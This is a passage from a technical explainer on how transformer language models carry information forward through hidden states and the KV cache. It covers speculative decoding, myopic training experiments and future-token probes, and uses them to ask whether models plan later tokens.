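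Such small errors can change a text under greedy decoding because the two highest logits are sometimes nearly equal. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) switched models between two 16-bit formats, which causes similar rounding differences, and found that 49 to 100% of prompts led to different texts. In one experiment, 59 of 100 maths prompts produced texts that diverged. The median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001 at the step where they diverged, compared with 5.9 in prompts whose texts agreed. In 24 of the 59 pairs, the two texts differed in length.

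### Results that the text does not state

Cached keys and values hold the results of work the network has already done on the text, so later passes can use them without repeating that work. The text determines these results, but they still have to be computed, just as the digits of "48,611 × 7,093" determine the product but someone still has to multiply.

A token's cached keys and values can depend on all the text before it. The vector that enters the first layer for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans (apart from any marking of its position), but the keys and values in higher layers can differ. If a system computes the cache for a passage on its own and later reuses it after other text, the entries deviate from those the network would have computed with that text in place. *DARIC* (2026) describes this deviation as a basic limit on output quality. Diffusion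 language models have this problem even within a single text, because they attend in both directions and a new token can change the keys and values of every other token. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) caches only tokens that are some distance from the latest ones, with a small loss of accuracy.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, looked in the cache for one unstated result, whether the model's answer is correct. They averaged each token's cached values over all layers, measured how much this average changed in length and direction from one token to the next, and combined the changes into a score. They judged the score by how often it was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems, the cache score was higher for the correct answer 75%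 of the time, compared with 47% for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. On the competition problems of MATH, the figures were 64% and 63%.

The results for a second model, Qwen2-7B, are weaker evidence than the large gap in scores suggests. The cache scores 84% on MATH, compared with 12% to 16% for the output probabilities. But a score of 12% means the answers are ranked backwards, and reversing the ranking would give 88%. The TheoremQA result for Llama is therefore the best evidence that the cache holds a usable sign of correctness beyond what the output probabilities provide. It doesn't show that Llama uses this sign when it writes.

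### Two routes to later passes

What the network works out at one position can affect later tokens by two routes, and they enter the network at different heights.

The first route is the drawn token. It enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it, but it carries little information. gpt-oss has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so a single token can convey at most 17.6 bits. The text shows that the software drew "salty", for example, but not that "hot" had been more probable.

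The other route is the cache, which can hold far more information but can be read only from higher layers. The hidden state at "too" after layer 10 supplies the keys and values for layer 11, so later positions can read them only when they reach layer 11. If the network combines them with something else at "salty" in layer 11, the next position can read the combination only in layer 12. With full attention, a position can read a stored result from any number of tokens back in one step, but every further step of work on that result moves it up at least one layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can run through the cache alone.

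The output of the network's last layer never enters the cache, because no further layer turns it into keys and values, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Hidden States Drift*. This output can influence later text only by changing the probabilities from which the software draws the next token. If the network first computed a rhyme word in its last layer, for instance, the next pass would have to compute it again. A plan that carries over from one pass to the next without appearing in the text must therefore be present in a lower layer.

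Liu and colleagues also describe how a hidden state and the cache preserve different information. In the attention formula, a position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the mixture. The weights come from the current query, which training has fitted largely to the next prediction, so a word that matters only ten tokens later may hardly affect the current hidden state. Its key and value remain in the cache, however, and a later query can still give them a high weight. The network therefore doesn't have to carry everything it will need from one hidden state to the next.

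### When the drawn token contradicts a forecast

The random draw can conflict with what the network had computed about the next words. Suppose that after "At the firm she works as", the hidden states at "as" represent "accountant", but the software draws "a" instead of "an". By Pakniyat's proof, the cache entries at "as" are the same as they would have been if the software had drawn "an", and no later step corrects them.

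The next pass starts from the vector for "a" and can attend to the entries at "as", including any features of "accountant". The network can avoid producing "a accountant" in two ways. In the heads that would pass on the "accountant" features, the query at "a" can match the key at "as" poorly, so the values at "as" get little weight. Or those heads can pass the features on, and later layers can outweigh them, for example by lowering the score of every word that begins with a vowel sound.

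Under teacher forcing, the training text often continues with a token that the network gave a low probability. The loss at the next position then rewards a good prediction based on the actual token, with the keys and values from earlier positions still in place. Training therefore favours networks that can set aside a failed forecast.

An outdated entry may also remain partly useful. Features specific to "accountant" don't help after "a", but features that represent a job in finance would support "bookkeeper" equally well. Pakniyat's proof shows only that the old entries stay in the cache. How strongly an abandoned word influences the text depends on the model and has to be measured.

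### Information that outlives its source

If the software deletes old entries from the cache, the remaining ones can contain traces of text that the model can no longer attend to. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, used this to test whether information moves forward through the cache. They limited five models to a cache of 512 positions, without further training. Once the cache was full, the software deleted the oldest entry for each new token and left the others unchanged, although the network had computed them while older text was still available.

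Each prompt gave a secret code, such as "ER", then filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended with a question about the code. The experimenters compared the next-token scores of four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For comparison, they ran each model on the full prompt and on only the last 512 tokens, processed from scratch. Accuracy with the full prompt was nearly perfect.

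They varied the amount of filler to control when the code left the cache. When the last processing step could still attend to the code directly, all five models were right in 100% of trials, even though the code was no longer among the last 512 tokens. Models that processed only those 512 tokens from scratch averaged 24.4%. Prompts with slightly more filler are more informative, because the last step could no longer attend to the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 100 trials per cell. The offset is the distance in tokens from the code to the start of the last 512 tokens, and direct access ends at an offset of 2. In the second and third columns of results, a longer phrase introduced the code.

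| Model | Short phrase, offset 2 | Long phrase, offset 2 | Long phrase, offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 | 30 | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | 35 | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 |

Since the code's entry was gone, the correct answers must have come from later entries that had picked up information about the code. But at these short offsets, the code left the cache while the model was processing the question. The first words of the question could still attend to the code, so their entries may have carried the answer forward. This would still be a relay through the cache, but over a few tokens and with the question already known.

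A third experiment rules out this possibility. An instruction at the beginning said that the secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code came after 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and more filler after the code placed it up to 256 tokens outside the last 512 tokens. When the code was at least 32 tokens outside, it had left the cache before the question began. In these trials, with fewer than 512 tokens of filler between instruction and code, Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026, was still right 95.4% of the time and Mistral 54.2%. With 512 or more, the instruction had also left the cache before the model reached the code. Glimmer then scored 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, averaged over 1,200 trials each, while the other three models stayed close to chance.

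To carry the code this far, the network had to copy it from position to position, and each copy uses at least one layer. A layer with a window of $W$ tokens can move information by at most $W - 1$ positions, so $L$ layers can move it by at most $L(W - 1)$. For 32 layers and a window of 512, the limit is 16,352 tokens. The distances measured in practice are well below this limit.

Glimmer and Mistral are also the only two of the five models whose published designs include attention limited to a window. Training with such windows may have taught them to pass information along. But the models also differ in size, data and numerical precision, so DeLise and Cromelin treat this as a hypothesis and propose to test it by training matched models. They did not trace which cache entries carried the code, and a choice among four short codes provides little evidence of how much of an ordinary conversation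 would survive.

The experiments show that networks can store information at a position where it is not part of the text and use it in later passes, which is one precondition for planning. But in these experiments the information was a token the model had already read, and carrying a past token forward is easier than working out a future one.

### Checking several drafted tokens in one pass

Causal attention and the cache also let a model generate more than one token per forward pass. In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes a few tokens, one after another. The full model then processes them all in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position. This pass usually takes only slightly longer than a pass for a single token.

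The software then goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. If the draft model gave a token the probability $q(x)$ and the full model gives it $p(x)$, the software accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

When speculative decoding first rejects a draft token, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the full model did. It draws in proportion to the shortfall $\max(p(x) - q(x), 0)$, where $p$ is the full model's probability and $q$ is the draft model's. If it accepts every draft, it draws one extra token from the full model's probabilities, which the same pass has already computed. *FACT* (2026) therefore counts $k + 1$ tokens for a normal round with $k$ accepted drafts.

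This rule leaves the full model's probabilities unchanged. In the table, the full model's probabilities come from the first soup example, and the draft model's are invented.

| Token | Draft model | Full model | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| hot | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
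| salty | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The draft model proposes "too" more often than it should, so the software accepts it only two times out of three. As a result, 20% of rounds end in a rejection. The replacement is "hot" three times out of four and "cold" otherwise, which exactly makes up the shortfall in the draft model's probabilities for these two words. In general, the chance of drafting and accepting a token is $q(x) \times \min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(q(x), p(x))$. The replacement step adds $p(x) - \min(q(x), p(x))$, and the sum is $p(x)$. Both *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) contain this proof.

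*LoopSpec* (2026) emphasises that the result holds for any draft model, so a poor one slows generation but doesn't change the distribution of texts. If each round drafts four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being accepted once any before it are accepted, a round would yield 3.4 tokens on average. As with caching, the claim that the distribution is unchanged assumes exact arithmetic, and *FACT* treats agreement under rounding as a separate check.

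Text that appears several tokens at a time is not evidence that the full model planned them. A separate model can draft the tokens, and the full model only computes ordinary next-token probabilities for them. But many current draft models take the full model's hidden states as input, and their success depends partly on how much information those states contain about the next few tokens. Liu and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B as the full model and EAGLE-3, a one-layer model that reads Qwen3-8B's hidden states, as the draft model. Qwen3-8B accepted the first drafted token 64% of the time. When it had accepted the first six, it accepted the seventh 47% of the time. For a draft model with no information from Qwen3-8B, the rate was 24% at every position.

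They also built draft models that read the full model's cache instead of its hidden states. If hidden states favour the next token and the cache preserves everything, the cache should be the better source for later drafts. With one layer, the cache version did worse at every reported step, falling from 49% to 35%. With four layers, it started at 61% and fell only to 50% by the seventh draft, slightly above EAGLE-3. This fits the idea that the cache holds more of the information needed to predict later tokens, but that a draft model needs several layers to form the right queries. But the four-layer model also had more computing power, so the comparison is uneven.

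EAGLE-3 had written six tokens of its own before it proposed the seventh, and it could use them as input. A 47% acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3-8B had already worked out that token.

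## Why next-token training can prepare for later tokens

Training can teach a network to store information for later tokens, even though it scores each position only on its prediction of the next token. Attention lets later positions use hidden states from earlier ones, and the training signal travels back along the same connections. An error in predicting the fiftieth token can therefore change how the network computes the hidden state at the tenth.

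### How a later error reaches an earlier position

Developers train networks by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works backwards, calculating how a small change in each number inside the network would change the loss. Take a text with two positions, whose predictions have losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and let $h_1$ stand for the hidden states at position 1. The network uses the same weights $\theta$ at both positions, but the sum is easier to follow if each position has its own copy, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The loss $\ell_1$ depends only on $\theta_1$. The loss $\ell_2$ depends on both copies, because attention at position 2 reads keys and values computed from $h_1$. The gradient of the total loss is

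$$\nabla_\theta(\ell_1 + \ell_2) = \frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial \theta_2} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial \theta_1}}_{\text{earlier work for later use}}$$

with both copies set equal to $\theta$ at the end. The term with the brace rewards position 1 for computing whatever lowers the loss at position 2, even if it does nothing for position 1's own prediction. How strong this signal is depends on attention. If an attention head at position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.5, half of the signal at the head's output reaches the value vector at position 1, and if the weight is near zero, almost none does.

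During training, a later token changes only the network's weights, not the hidden states already computed at earlier positions in the same text. The network can therefore learn to compute information that tended to be useful later in similar training texts, but it has no access to the later tokens of the text it is processing.

For a text of 64 tokens, the training gradient has 64 terms for the positions' own next-token predictions and 2,016 for pairs of an earlier and a later position. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured both parts of the gradient in public training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. They found that the next-token part was larger throughout training, even though it has fewer terms.

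### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network learns to compute certain features because they help with later predictions, even though they don't help with the present one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that most help the present prediction also happen to help later ones.

An example of a breadcrumb would be a feature that marks the topic as food after "The soup was too". It makes "salty" more likely as the next word and "eat" more likely a few words later. Pre-caching could occur in a multiplication problem where zeros pad every number to a fixed length. Once the padding has begun, the network can predict the next zero without multiplying, so any multiplication it does at that position must be for the digits of the answer.

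Such clear cases are rare in ordinary text. The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) points to experiments in which models retrieve facts about a noun as soon as it appears. At "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". But "in Paris" could also come next, so the model could be retrieving the location to predict the next word or to prepare for later ones.

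As a toy example, suppose $h_1$ is a single number, the loss at position 1 is $(h_1 - 1)^2$ and the loss at position 2 is $(h_1 - 3)^2$. Ordinary training settles on $h_1 = 2$, for a total loss of 2. Without the cross-position term, training settles on $h_1 = 1$, which minimizes the loss at position 1 but raises the total to 4. If the loss at position 2 were $(h_1 - 1)^2$ instead, the best value for both positions would be 1, and removing the term would not change the total loss. Pre-caching therefore predicts that a model trained without the term will do worse at later positions, while breadcrumbs predicts little difference.

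Both explanations concern why training produced a feature, not what the feature represents. A pre-cached feature may represent something about the past, such as an open bracket, and a feature that represents a later word may arise without any cross-position gradient. In the earlier example of the firm's old letters and deeds, a network that represents "archivist" can give "an" a better probability, so reducing the loss on "an" already favors that representation. The blog post makes the same point about chess, where predicting the next move may require working out the replies to it. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore not necessarily evidence against planning.

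### Training without the cross-position gradient

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with a method they call myopic training. The forward pass is unchanged, so each position still attends to all earlier ones. But gradients from the loss at a later position can't pass into the hidden states of earlier positions. The later loss still trains the matrices that compute keys and values from those states, so the network can learn to use whatever information they contain, but it doesn't train the network to store information there for later use. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure leads to weights that are best for the present predictions, given a fixed past. The proof assumes a convex loss, which real networks don't have.

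Their test was the first direct one with published figures. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had reported informal runs with four ordinary and four myopic models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking the gradient reduced performance slightly in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but the post gives no figures for the reduction and warns readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

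To check that transformers can pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues constructed a task that is very hard without it. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The network only has to repeat $x_n$ when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten preceding numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer transformer can do this if layer 1 computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position, even though the result doesn't help at that position. Layer 2 at a later position then only has to add up ten stored results. Otherwise, layer 2 has to compute all ten sines at once. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

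| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero. In the ordinary models, a linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state after layer 1 but could read the sines of earlier positions only after layer 2, as the pre-caching method requires. Training produced a network that computes these sines even though, with $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the stored values are never used, because the switch stays off at all ten positions that could use them.

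Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of ordinary language, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained for the next token only, reading the ordinary model's stored states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Myopic training raised the loss by 0.12, so the model typically gave the true next token about 11% less probability. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 under ordinary training and by 1.93 under myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit of context does not depend on gradients from later tokens' losses to earlier positions. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary model near the start of a text and fell behind as the text grew longer, as one would expect if it uses none of its capacity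 to store information for later tokens.

The model with a loss of 3.26 shows how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the next one. It reads a finished ordinary model's hidden states at all earlier positions, so it can use all its own computation for the next token, yet its loss is only 0.02 lower. For a network of this size, then, most of what later positions use is breadcrumbs, information computed to predict the next token that also helps predict later ones. The experiment used passages of 64 tokens, so it could not detect preparation for tokens further ahead than that.

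Wu and colleagues also compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss grew with model size. They started these runs from models that were already trained, because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. Those models had already learned whatever pre-caching ordinary training produces, so the gaps partly reflect how much of it myopic training removed in a short run. The direction of the trend agrees with janus's informal results, but its size is uncertain.

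The two models differed more in the multiplication experiment. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. Longer padding improved the ordinary model, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model could use the extra positions for computation. The myopic model's training did not reward using them, and it had to find the relevant digits in a longer input.

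In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one in GPT-2, although the models are far smaller. Some of the gap may come from where they blocked the gradient. By their description, they blocked it after the network had computed the keys and values of earlier positions, so later losses could not train the matrices that produce them. Wu and colleagues blocked it one step earlier, which left those matrices trainable. A model trained in the stricter way may do badly both because it has not learned to use information from earlier positions and because those positions contain nothing prepared for later ones.

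### Tracing features to their gradient paths

A gap in loss doesn't tell us which features come from pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues attribute individual features to parts of the training signal. For a feature of the hidden state at one position and layer, they split the gradient into

- a direct part, from the loss on the very next token, passing through that hidden state
- a pre-cached part, from losses at later positions, also passing through that hidden state
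- a shared part, which bypasses that hidden state but changes the same weights.

The parts add up exactly to the full gradient. The shared part provides an explanation that Wu and colleagues did not consider. Because the network applies the same weights at every position, a computation that helps at position 40 also runs at position 10, even if it is useless there, and myopic training does not prevent this.

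To measure each part's contribution, Rofin and colleagues first train a model to the end and fit a probe, which gives a direction $w$ along which the hidden state $r$ encodes the feature. They then repeat the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At every step they calculate how far each part of the update reduces the mismatch

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_{\theta} \rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*} \rangle\right)^2$$

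between the current weights $\theta$ and the final weights $\theta^*$. Adding up the reductions over the whole run gives each part's influence on the feature.

Some tests used tasks where the useful features were known. In one, the model reads ten random tokens and then has to output the token that most often followed "A". It should mark each token that comes after an "A", although the mark doesn't help it predict the next token while the tokens are still random. Ordinary models were right at least 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. This is a clear case of pre-caching, but the stored feature concerns the preceding token, not a future one.

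Another model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. Its hidden states also encode squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the pre-cached influence (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared influence (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive. Much of this apparently useless information therefore seems to come from shared weights rather than from preparation for later moves, though the result rests on a single training run.

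In the models trained on children's stories, features for parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct signal, and probes detected them about equally well in myopic models. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token was. In the middle layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence. The model received only 64-token excerpts, so it had to infer this position from the content.

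Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed one feature at the token where it was most active and measured the change in the model's probabilities for the tokens after it, with the text held fixed. If $d_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for token $j$ with and without the feature, and the removal happens at position $i$, the ratio is

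$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

The ratio $Q$ is low for a feature that mostly affects the next token and high for one that mostly affects later tokens. It was 0.011 for a feature for the article "An" and about 13,700 for a feature for class and method definitions in program code. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were over-represented among both the lowest and the highest values.

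Rofin and colleagues then tested whether features with a high $Q$ make later tokens predictable. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's hidden states. For each feature, they measured how closely its direction matched the directions that the map relied on most. If pre-caching explained lookahead, features with a higher $Q$ should match more closely, but the correlation between $Q$ and the match was negative at every distance. The features that helped to predict later tokens tended to be those that affected the next token, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

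### What the negative correlation leaves open

Rofin and colleagues conclude that lookahead in language models comes from the similarity of the features needed at different positions and "not from implicit planning". Their experiment is stronger evidence for the role of similar features than against implicit planning.

The ratio $Q$ divides a feature's effect on later tokens by its effect on the next token, so a plan that shapes the next word gets a low $Q$. If a feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an", removing it strongly changes the next prediction, and the method counts the feature as direct. But this feature is also planning in the sense used here, because it represents a later word and influences the word before it. The negative correlation is therefore compatible with many such features.

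A high $Q$ does not indicate planning either. A feature for the start of a class definition can affect many later tokens because the program has to follow a structure already in the text. If most pre-cached features record existing structure in this way, they will match a future-token map poorly, and they can outweigh a few features that represent later words. A correlation over about 14,500 features describes the general tendency and can't rule out exceptions.

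The measurements are also narrow. Rofin and colleagues took the features from one layer and followed their effects over ten tokens. Each of their maps is linear and predicts a token at one fixed distance, averaged over all kinds of text. A rhyme word at the end of a line is sometimes four tokens away and sometimes nine, so it would barely show up in such a map. They also point out that $Q$ describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model. A feature could have emerged through pre-caching early in training and become useful for the next token later.

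The result is evidence against the view that most of the short-range predictability of later tokens comes from features built specially for them.

### One hidden state for prediction and storage

In the toy case, $h_1 = 2$ was a compromise between 1, the best value for the current prediction, and 3, the best value for the later one. With two numbers instead of one, the network could have stored both values and reached a total loss of zero. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but this conflict may still arise in a network with limited capacity, because the output at a position depends on the same hidden states that supply that position's cached keys and values.

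Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, propose that predicting the next token competes with storing information for later ones, and that a model improves when each role has its own stream. Their model inserts a special token after every ordinary one. The keys and values computed at ordinary tokens stay in the cache. The special tokens produce the next-token probabilities, and the software discards their keys and values once they fall outside a window of 64 tokens. Both streams use the same weights.

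The extra token also gives the model more computation, which could improve it even without separating the roles. Monea and colleagues therefore trained two comparison models with the same extra token. One combines the roles again by keeping the special token's entries in the cache and limiting those of the ordinary tokens to the window. The other keeps all entries, which doubles the memory. They trained each model on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives the loss per token for five model sizes, in millions of parameters.

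| Model | 53 | 131 | 379 | 831 | 1,678 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.107 | 2.858 | 2.648 | 2.537 | 2.458 |
| Extra token, roles combined | 3.086 | 2.829 | 2.611 | 2.491 | 2.410 |
| Extra token, all entries kept | 3.073 | 2.829 | 2.610 | 2.495 | 2.411 |
| Extra token, roles separated | 3.065 | 2.810 | 2.591 | 2.470 | 2.390 |

The separated model had the lowest loss at every size, and its lead over the standard model grew with size from 0.042 to 0.068. Monea and colleagues take this as a sign that separation would help larger models even more. But the separated model's lead over the model with combined roles stayed at about 0.02. On that comparison, the gain grows because of the extra computation, and separation adds about the same small amount at each size. Most of these results come from a single run per model, though three repeated runs at the 131-million size confirmed the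 differences.

Their gradient measurements show that the two streams specialise. They compared the gradient from losses up to 512 tokens ahead with the gradient from the present loss. At every distance, this ratio was higher in the storage stream than in a standard transformer, and lower in the prediction stream. The separated model also depended more on its stored entries when it ran. Limiting the cache to 64 tokens raised its loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as it raised the loss of the model with combined roles. Better storage does not necessarily mean more planning, however, because much of the information useful at later positions is about earlier text.

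Separation roughly doubles the computation per training token, and that extra computation could instead go toward training a standard model on more text or with more parameters. When Monea and colleagues compared the two designs at equal computation, the standard one did better at small budgets, and the separated one overtook it only near the largest budget they tested.

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reduces the scheme's overhead. Its prediction stream reads the cached keys and values but adds nothing to the cache. In a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, this design lowered the loss from 2.8957 to 2.8673. When the standard model received the same number of arithmetic operations, its loss was 0.006 lower than the two-stream model's. Models that began as standard models and separated the streams later in training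 beat it by 0.005 to 0.009. Most of the improvement appeared within about 15 billion tokens of the switch, so a network that has learned to use one stream for both roles can adapt to two fairly quickly.

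## What hidden states reveal about later tokens

The training experiments show that networks benefit from preparing for later tokens, but not how many tokens ahead a trained model's hidden states hold information about. Researchers estimate that distance by training probes to predict later tokens from a single hidden state.

### How to train a future-token probe

To build a probe for the token four places ahead, researchers run the model on many texts and save the hidden state $h_i$ at each position $i$ after one chosen layer. They pair each state with the token at position $i + 4$. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe is often a single matrix and vector followed by a softmax,

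$$\hat{p}(x_{i+k}) = \text{softmax}(W_k h_i + b_k)$$

and training adjusts $W_k$ and $b_k$ until the true token gets a high probability. The researchers then test the probe on new texts and repeat the procedure for other layers and distances $k$. They count a prediction as correct if the true token is the probe's first guess (top-1 accuracy) or among its first five (top-5).

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because a probe that ignored the hidden state and always guessed the five most common tokens, such as the comma and "the", would often be right by the top-5 measure. The weakest useful baseline is a unigram model, which uses only the frequency of each token. Stricter baselines also use the preceding text. The horizon estimate is the largest distance at which the probe still beats the baseline. Suppose a probe's top-5 accuracy is 70% at one token, 45% at two, 30%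 at four and 22% at eight, and the unigram model scores 22%. The horizon is then at least four tokens and less than eight. If a stricter baseline that uses the last few words scores 30% at four tokens, the estimate for the same model drops below four.

A hidden state can't contain more information about later tokens than the text it was computed from:

$$I(h_i;\, x_{i+k}) \le I(x_1, \dots, x_i;\, x_{i+k})$$

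Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No probe can therefore outperform a perfect text-based predictor. When a probe outperforms an imperfect one, the network has already computed something from the text that the predictor can't.

### Future Lens

The starting point for this research is *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The paper tested four methods for recovering up to three tokens after the next one from a single hidden state. Two of the methods were linear probes. One predicted the later token directly, and the other predicted the final-layer hidden state from which the model would produce that token.

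The other two methods inserted the hidden state into a run on a different input. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". In the first of these methods, Pal and colleagues took the hidden state at "in", inserted it into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and checked whether the model then continued with "New York City". In the last method, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to draw out as much as possible about the later token.

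The trained prompt worked best, predicting the token after the next one with a top-1 accuracy of over 48%, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which uses counts of token pairs. This accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer. The linear probes were right only about a quarter of the time at layer 14, where the trained prompt did best.

The 48% figure overstates what one hidden state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy also rose from 26% where the model had been least confident of its next token to 95% where it had been most confident. According to their equations, the transplanted run also receives the tokens in between, so "New" is already in its input when it has to produce "York". GPT-J can often predict "York" from "New"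 without any transplanted state, so the same run without the transplant would be a stricter baseline.

Researchers still use the method for short distances. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, applied it to three small models at the point where the models choose between "a" and "an". They report that the hidden state at that point already predicts the word after the article.

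### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, extended the distance to eight tokens in much larger models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and had each model continue them with greedy decoding. They trained linear probes at different layers and distances to predict the tokens the model had written. Top-5 accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it overlapped the unigram baseline in every layer of all three models.

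This was a control for an experiment on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break and probes predict it far better. How far ahead probes can predict a word therefore depends on how tightly the text constrains that word, and eight tokens is not a fixed limit of these models.

The probes may also have had too little data to find a weak signal. Ma and Rui tested on about 21,000 positions from 200 passages, so their 1,000 training passages would have supplied roughly 100,000 positions. A linear probe for Qwen3-32B has almost 780 million weights (5,120 × 151,936). *LightMTP* (2026) used up to two million positions for each distance, with smaller models. On the same test positions, its probes still found differences between models trained in different ways at twelve or more tokens ahead. These differences could not arise if every probe had relied only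 on the same token frequencies.

Another study, *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), decoded whole paragraphs from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at paragraph breaks. It estimated that these states held about as much information about the upcoming paragraph as seeing the next five to ten tokens would provide, and found only weak signs of a longer outline. Most of this information appeared when the model processed the break, so a probe placed a few tokens earlier would have measured a shorter planning horizon.

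### Tele-Lens and chain-of-thought reasoning

Ordinary prose rarely requires a model to know what it will write eight tokens later. Reasoning problems might, because the steps have to lead to an answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models while they wrote out their reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state $h$ through a small network and then through the model's own output matrix $L$:

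$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GeLU}((h + e_k)A)\,B\,L\big)$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ pass the state through a 256-number bottleneck, GeLU is a nonlinear function, and the vector $e_k$ sets how far ahead the probe predicts. $A$, $B$ and $e_k$ are learned, and $L$ is fixed. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

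They used Qwen3-32B as released and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they trained with reinforcement learning to reason about the test tasks. The specialist model wrote about a tenth as much reasoning as Qwen3-32B, and they treat its foresight as an upper bound for these tasks.

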